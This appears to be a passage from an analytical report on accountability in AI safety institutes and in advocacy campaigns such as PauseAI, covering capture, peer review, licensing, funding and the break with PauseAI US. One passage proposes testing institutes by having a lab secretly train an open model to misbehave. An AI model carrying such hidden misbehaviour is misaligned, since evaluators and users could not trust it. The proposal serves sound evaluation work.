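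Capture also looks different, because an institute inside a ministry is supposed to take orders from a minister. The danger is that the minister will withhold an awkward result, or that the institute will soften one to stay on good terms with a developer. An institute that tests unreleased models by agreement needs the developer's continued cooperation. Adan and colleagues cite researchers who argue that evaluators who depend on companies for access are under pressure to avoid findings that might end that access, even if nobody censors them.

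The network's reputation could lead one government to accept another's weak test. Suppose an institute relies on an automatic judge like the one in the Japanese tests and reports half the true rate of harmful answers. The developer shows the result to a government that has no institute, and officials accept it because a member of the network ran the test. They would be relying on the network's reputation alone, because the network has not promised that members will recognise one another's results. Institutes have no donors to lose over another member's scandal, but if the model later caused harm, these officials might well trust the other nine institutes less.

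### Could the institutes review one another?

GANHRI can downgrade a national human rights institution's rating without excluding the institution. Its rating system could be a model for AI safety institutes, which already exchange methods and can't easily expel anyone.

Mistakes in the joint reports show that an outside reviewer would be useful. Vij and colleagues put both of their models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The publicly downloadable versions of Mistral Large had 123 billion at the time, so either the size or the name of the model is wrong. In their detailed analysis of the cybersecurity tests, Seah and colleagues found that greater randomness hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but their summary of key findings swaps the two models. Both reports list dozens of contributors from several institutes, but a reviewer who had not worked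 on the tests might have caught either mistake in a day.

GANHRI's standard would not suit the institutes well, because the Paris Principles are largely about independence from government. Most of the institutes would fail it because their governments chose not to make them independent. Reviewers could ask narrower questions, such as who can stop an institute from publishing and whether a developer can change its conclusions. A better starting point would be AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluators described by Adan and colleagues, which covers access to the model, computing power, time and freedom of analysis.

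Secrecy would be harder to overcome. Some of the most important tests concern weapons or unreleased models, and an institute may have promised the developer or its own security services not to share the details. Reviewers could examine its methods on less sensitive work, but they would have to assume that it is as careful with secret tests.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Only the British and Singaporean institutes have run models in all three exercises, so they would review almost everyone else, and each would be the most obvious reviewer for the other. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would produce more qualified reviewers but slow each exercise.

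A bad review might have no consequences for an institute. The network has no voting rights to withdraw, and its ratings would lack the United Nations authority that people attach to GANHRI's. An American institute with instructions to resist foreign regulation is unlikely to welcome a grade from French or Kenyan reviewers. Governments could create an incentive by announcing that they would give weight only to results from institutes that had passed a review. Developers would then have a reason to prefer those institutes, because a favourable result from them would count in more countries.

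GANHRI's five-year review cycle would also be too slow for AI safety institutes. An institute might test several generations of models between reviews, so reviews would need to be much more frequent. They should also assess how an institute works, since a judgment of a single test would soon be out of date.

The members could start with a blind test of the institutes, which would be simpler than ratings. An outside laboratory would take a model that anyone can download and train it to misbehave in ways that only the laboratory knew. Every institute would then test the model and publish its findings. This would avoid most of the secrecy and allow each institute's findings to be compared with a known answer as well as with the other institutes' findings. The questions would have to be new, because the prompts from the second exercise are already public.

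The sample would also have to be much larger. Suppose two equally good institutes test an agent that behaves safely 46% of the time, and each uses 156 tasks drawn at random from the same large pool. In 19 cases out of 20, their results would differ by up to 11 percentage points through chance alone. To reduce that range to three points, each institute would need about 2,100 tasks. With fewer, members could easily mistake a chance difference for poor testing. No member could force another to take part, but other governments would at least know which institutes had shown that their tests can find a fault.

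## Campaigns and coalitions on AI

A campaign can choose which groups use its name, unlike the network of AI safety institutes, where governments decide who belongs. PauseAI, a movement that wants an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, adopted a charter for its groups in March 2026, three years after it began. Later that year it publicly broke with PauseAI US, which had its own leaders and legal status and which the charter apparently did not bind.

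### From a chat server to a charter

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on Discord, an online group chat service. About three years later, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, co-wrote *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026), which appealed for funds. By then the movement had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in total. About 200 people applied to volunteer each month, and a march in London that February had drawn about 300.

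For much of that time, starting a group was easy. PauseAI's guide for national groups told organisers to describe their project on Discord and contact an oversight team, which would give them an email address. They could then adapt the logo and copy the website's code. National groups typically had their own legal entity, site and social media accounts, and PauseAI encouraged them to raise their own money. It expected them to follow the common strategy but adapt it to their country. The guide said PauseAI would coach and monitor the groups, but it didn't mention a licence or penalties.

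The charter that PauseAI Global (2026), the movement's centre, issued on 26 March is more formal. It describes a federation whose groups share a mission, values and a message but keep "significant local autonomy", and it sorts them into tiers by maturity and accountability. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the national chapter's lead or PauseAI Global's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website. A chapter has to show that it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold the movement's standards. It has all the duties of a local group and some others, and gets more support in return.

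Da Rui and Fournes list capture and drift among the ways the movement could fail, and describe several controls against them. Each chapter adopts a few founding documents, which it can add to but not contradict. It uses the name under a licence that the centre can revoke, and every member signs a code of conduct. Local groups refer regional journalists to their national chapter, and chapters refer important or national press requests to the centre's communications director. The centre also wants to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters rely on, though it had not finished taking them over when the appeal came out.

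Control of the accounts may matter more than the licence, because a centre can lock an account in minutes, while enforcing a licence may take a lawsuit. It is also the most dangerous of these powers, since a centre could use it to silence a chapter that correctly disagrees with it.

### Who watches the centre?

PauseAI's controls mostly protect the centre from its chapters. The warning signs of drift in the appeal are chapters or messages that diverge from the core values, and outsiders who join in order to take over. Neither would appear if the centre itself changed direction. The executive team reports to a board that includes Meindertsma, and senior volunteers and chapter leads can give advice through a council. But Da Rui and Fournes describe no assembly in which chapters vote, so PauseAI looks more like a franchise chain than like Amnesty. When a reader raised the danger of a captured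 leadership, PauseAI cited its structure and its leaders' commitment and integrity.

Fournes has argued that a precise demand also protects the movement, because political actors find it harder to capture people who joined to ask for one particular thing. That is plausible, but the exceptions to a precise demand can still be vague. One reader passed on a scenario in which AI companies set up a sham body to regulate themselves, win it a treaty exemption for "safety research", and then use the treaty to shut out everyone else, leaving PauseAI with a pause only on paper. To prevent this, a campaign has to say in advance which exemptions it would reject.

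The appeal also calls the pause an instrument and says PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. This is sensible, but the appeal doesn't say who would decide whether another instrument was better.

Colleagues in other chapters can catch some mistakes that formal controls miss. A director of PauseAI Australia described a proposal by one of its volunteers for ethical investment guidelines that would consider catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could exploit such guidelines, and gave examples from greenwashing.

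Pressure to address the concerns of a broader public may be harder to resist. Another Australian director estimated that about half of the people who join there care much less about human extinction than about other harms from AI. The chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. A supporter who joined the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. The same person disputed the fundraising appeal's claim that people at the closing assembly had come to support a pause "of their own accord", saying that the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march. If so, the claim was a failure of quality control.

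Leaving extinction out of one speech is a tactical choice. PauseAI has also campaigned on jobs as a way to introduce the subject, a tactic its members can judge openly. It would become mission drift if speakers kept leaving extinction out because jobs drew bigger crowds, without anyone having decided that PauseAI should become a campaign about employment.

### A centre that may run out of money

PauseAI spent an average of less than $200,000 a year in its first three years. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that just keeping the new professional centre going would cost $300,000 a year. Their money was due to run out in October 2026, though Fournes later reported that one donation would extend this by about two months.

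A donor whose single gift decides whether staff keep their jobs has influence over them, even without asking for anything. In 2025 PauseAI expanded with money from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on risks from advanced technology. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a single volunteer initiated and funded the movement's conference in Brussels. These examples show that PauseAI would be in trouble if it lost the support of a few people, though they aren't evidence that those people control it.

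Underfunding can also make a group timid. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a survey of grassroots groups published on 25 November, Gates (2026) argued that underfunded groups develop a scarcity mindset and then fail to act when they could achieve a lot. Vael Gates founded one such group, so the argument is informed, but it also comes from someone who wants donors to give.

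Fournes said PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. The Australian chapter expected to carry on. Quality control would probably suffer more than the chapters, because it depends on people to answer press requests, read what chapters publish and decide when to revoke a licence. The French chapter is more secure, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll.

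### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI US is an American charity that lobbies lawmakers, organises volunteers and raises its own funds. Its place in the wider movement was never very clear. In February 2026, PauseAI's website still gave it as an example of the network's national organisations and listed its head, Holly Elmore, among the leaders of national chapters. A few months later, Da Rui and Fournes began their appeal by saying that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

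Some readers found this inadequate. One argued that anything either organisation did would reflect on the other unless the name changed, whatever disclaimers were made. Another, who works on AI safety, said that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him and others personally. He said she had compared him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that employees of the AI company Anthropic also attended, and that both organisations had refused when he asked them to take a stand against this. He also quoted her as saying that "my tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince".

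An employee of PauseAI US replied that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with the offices of their members of Congress. He also defended telling people that it is morally wrong to work for an AI company, especially if they believe the company may well destroy humanity.

In late summer 2026, PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US. It said it would keep criticising harmful actions, but it condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also argued that a movement will not win by vilifying the people it wants to persuade. It welcomed American supporters who wanted to keep working with PauseAI.

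Elmore defends confrontation by arguing that AI is an emergency, that polite criticism is easy to ignore, and that an angry exchange can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She has also argued that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. That may be true, but it should worry her supporters a little, because a campaign that raises money by denouncing people has a financial reason to keep finding targets.

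The break left the name in dispute. Some supporters thought PauseAI Global should rename itself, while others objected that this would reward the organisation it had just disowned. According to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, hundreds of people marched in London in November with PauseAI's British chapter, which was still using the name.

### Should a campaign judge people's character?

Those who thought the break was overdue mostly argued that the association with PauseAI US put other people off. Some possible recruits in Britain had stayed away because they assumed the whole movement endorsed Elmore's style. Funders who disliked PauseAI US were reluctant to support anything with the same name. Safety researchers inside AI companies, who can supply evidence that persuades politicians, are also less likely to help a movement that calls them evil.

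Several critics of the statement thought Elmore's attacks were unfair but that PauseAI had given a bad reason for objecting to them. They considered it part of a campaign's job to say when an AI company's leaders are dishonest, because people decide whom to trust partly by judging character, and a company's promises mean little if its leaders are dishonest. On this view, Elmore's fault was that she accused people on poor evidence. A campaign that exaggerated the dangers of AI would likewise be expected to correct its claims rather than stop talking about danger.

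The argument about nonviolence intensified because Elmore had called for AI developers to face something like the Nuremberg trials. Some readers took this as a threat, since the Nuremberg court convicted people of crimes that had not been defined in law beforehand, and hanged some of them. Others replied that societies use fair trials in place of violence, so asking for one can't break a rule against violence.

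The critics are right about the rule. When Da Rui and Fournes listed association with violence as a danger, they meant factions that advocate or use it. Stretching the word "violence" to cover insults makes it less useful when somebody makes a real threat. A better argument for restraint is that singling out individuals might encourage an unstable follower to target one of them. That would justify a rule against personal abuse, but not one against saying that an executive broke his word.

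PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* already has something close to the narrower rule. It bans threats, name-calling and singling people out for ridicule, although its provisions on alcohol and unwanted contact suggest that it is mainly about how people treat one another at events. For public statements, one sensible suggestion was that an organisation should report what people did, such as dropping a safety commitment, and leave judgments of their character to individuals. Elmore had made that separation impossible for PauseAI US by declaring that her posts represented the organisation.

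So far, the new position is not mission drift, because PauseAI announced it openly, gave reasons connected with its purpose and could withdraw it. It is less certain that the right people made the decision, because PauseAI's published structure lets chapters advise but not vote. One critic suspected that the real motive was fear of upsetting large funders. Nobody produced evidence of that, but members could test it over time by checking whether PauseAI still criticises AI companies when doing so is awkward for a donor.

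### Which controls could have reached PauseAI US?

If PauseAI US had signed a revocable licence, PauseAI Global could have withdrawn the name. It published a disendorsement instead, which suggests that no such licence existed. The code of conduct and the rule about press requests had the same weakness, since both bind only groups that have agreed to them. A trademark claim might well have failed, as Freecycle's did, for lack of supervision.

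PauseAI Global still controlled what it owned, so it could take Elmore off its website, close a shared channel or cancel an email address. These steps would have little effect on a charity with its own staff, supporters and donors.

Offering the charter to PauseAI US in March 2026 would probably also have been too late. Like Greenpeace's San Francisco office, PauseAI US had little to gain by signing. It might have agreed when it first wanted the logo, but at that time PauseAI gave logo files to anyone who came with a plan.

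A public disendorsement was therefore the strongest measure left, apart from PauseAI Global changing its own name. Journalists and donors who pay attention will learn from it that the two are separate, but most people who see "PauseAI" on a placard will never read it. It also left PauseAI Global without an American group. One reader of the appeal, who thought highly of PauseAI's strategy, had not donated because it had no operation in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced AI. He guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones, though he admitted he had no evidence for the number. PauseAI Global now has to build a rival American group with a confusingly similar name or leave the most important country to an organisation it no longer endorses.

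### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Reporters linked the suspect to PauseAI's public Discord server, and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) described the questions both groups then faced. Stop AI is a separate, more confrontational American group. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team had served Altman a subpoena while he was on stage in San Francisco.

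PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the attacks on Altman and his home. It also said that many people in the industry believe they are trapped in a race they can't stop, and that PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry. PauseAI defended the same attitude towards opponents when it broke with PauseAI US.

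Stop AI gave a more specific account, saying that the suspect had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after getting a firm yes, several months before the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, told Fortune that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought nonviolent organising had become more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

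Stop AI's experience shows that a policy does not guarantee conduct. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the group had an explicit policy of nonviolence from its beginning and that members liked to cite research on why peaceful resistance works. Yet according to Fortune, one of its co-founders allegedly assaulted another leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Stop AI said that it had removed him and another founder from the group in 2025.

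An advocacy group is much more responsible for a co-founder than for a man who once asked a question on its forum. A group chooses its leaders, gives them authority and can watch how they behave. But anyone can join an open chat server, and moderators can't reliably pick out the dangerous members. Suppose one of a server's 10,000 members is planning an attack. A check that would catch him 90% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of the others would flag about 100 harmless people and at most one attacker.

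A campaign is more fairly judged by what it encouraged, what it knew and what it did next. If Stop AI's account is accurate, the group had a clear rule and enforced it. But the question was unusual enough to warrant a private follow-up, and anyone who takes a ban on discussing violence seriously will stop talking where moderators can see them. A campaign therefore also needs someone to whom moderators can pass worrying messages, and a rule about when that person calls the police.

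Some critics argue that a movement that warns of human extinction is bound to produce violence. *You can't trust violence* argues that movements turn violent surprisingly rarely and that nonviolence generally works better, but concedes that the best-known research concerns struggles for independence or regime change. One attack can't settle this question, but it does show that a campaign with an alarming message should expect outsiders to search its chat logs after any violence, and should run its server with that in mind.

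### Coalitions whose members keep their own names

Organisations can also campaign together without becoming chapters of a larger organisation. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 members on four continents, including research centres, policy institutes and advocacy groups. They work together on policy, messaging, markets, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, and the design of AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair".

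Groups can also cooperate more loosely by signing a joint statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI.

Such alliances avoid most of the trouble between PauseAI and PauseAI US. If one member's leader insults somebody, few people will cancel a donation to another signatory, such as a teachers' union. A member that disagrees can withdraw its signature without a dispute over the name, and the alliance doesn't have to inspect its members' accounts or elections. A disreputable signatory can still embarrass the alliance, but the alliance can quickly remove that signatory's logo from its web page.

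Coalitions can nevertheless drift towards their funders' priorities. The steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition consists of Mila (a research institute in Quebec), Omidyar, Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute also fund other organisations. According to Fournes, the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, more than 28 times what PauseAI spent in three years. A small member that hopes for a grant has a reason not to challenge the committee's agenda, even if nobody on the committee would hold the challenge against it. The coalition's work on designing AI systems needs particular care, because the coalition could recommend technology that one of its leading members builds.

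Another risk is that members agree only on demands weak enough that none of them objects. Suppose each member has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed demand, independently of the others. Ten members will all accept it about 82% of the time, but fifty will do so only about 36% of the time. A large coalition that needs unanimity will therefore keep softening its demands or drop the difficult ones. PauseAI still demands a pause after signing the declaration, but if lawmakers come to regard the declaration as what the whole movement wants, they can support it and ignore the demand for a pause.

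A coalition can avoid this by choosing the demand first and then inviting organisations to join. Irreplaceable, an American campaign, did so for a national walkout on 20 October 2026 with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, among them National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The demand is much clearer than the declaration's, but most of the partners are on the political left, while the declaration also has conservative signatories. PauseAI wants to stay nonpartisan, so it would have to weigh the clearer demand against being associated with the left.

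### Choices for a new campaign

People starting a campaign on AI should first decide whether their groups need to share a name. A shared name helps a small group in a new country get meetings and recruits, but it also means that other groups using the name can damage its reputation. If the aim is to pass one law or hold one day of mass protest, a coalition is probably enough. However, much less organization remains afterward, because the coalition's members go back to their own work.

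If the groups share a name, each should sign a licence before it first uses the logo. A one-page licence that expires after a year would suit a handful of volunteers, and the campaign could ask for more once a group hires staff or registers a charity. This would slow growth somewhat and take staff time that a campaign like PauseAI barely has. People who think they have only two or three years to prevent a catastrophe will resent the delay, but PauseAI skipped this work at the beginning and had to deal with the consequences later.

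The centre should own the main domains and accounts, while each chapter keeps a copy of its own list of supporters. The copy protects the chapter if the centre goes bankrupt or abuses its power. It also lets a chapter take its supporters with it if it leaves, so the centre will have to keep chapters partly by being useful to them.

Chapters should be able to dismiss the board and should have to approve any change in the central demand. PauseAI moved in the other direction when it replaced a leadership group of about twenty people with a small executive team. It had a good reason, since different people had attended each meeting. Votes take time and give a hostile faction a reason to try to control them. A campaign could limit these problems by leaving daily decisions to the staff and holding votes only on those two matters.

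The nonviolence rule should cover only violence, threats and encouragement of either. A separate rule should require evidence for any accusation a leader or official account makes against a named person. Somebody outside the leadership would have to judge complaints, which would take time and will sometimes mean disciplining a popular speaker.

An open chat server brings in people a campaign would never otherwise find. A software developer who joined PauseAI's server in early 2026 was volunteering full time by March. A campaign would do better to keep its server open, state clearly that joining it doesn't make anyone a member, and give organising roles only to people someone in the campaign has met. Some keen volunteers will then have to wait, and reporters may still link the campaign to anyone who has been on the server.

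A campaign should build up several months of reserves and some income from members before it hires a large central staff. Gates would probably object that the chance to slow AI down may be gone by then, and that donors should move in weeks. If time is as short as Gates believes, the delay is a serious drawback. A campaign that decides to hire at once should at least publish how much of its income comes from its largest donor, so that its chapters can see who could close it by withdrawing funds.
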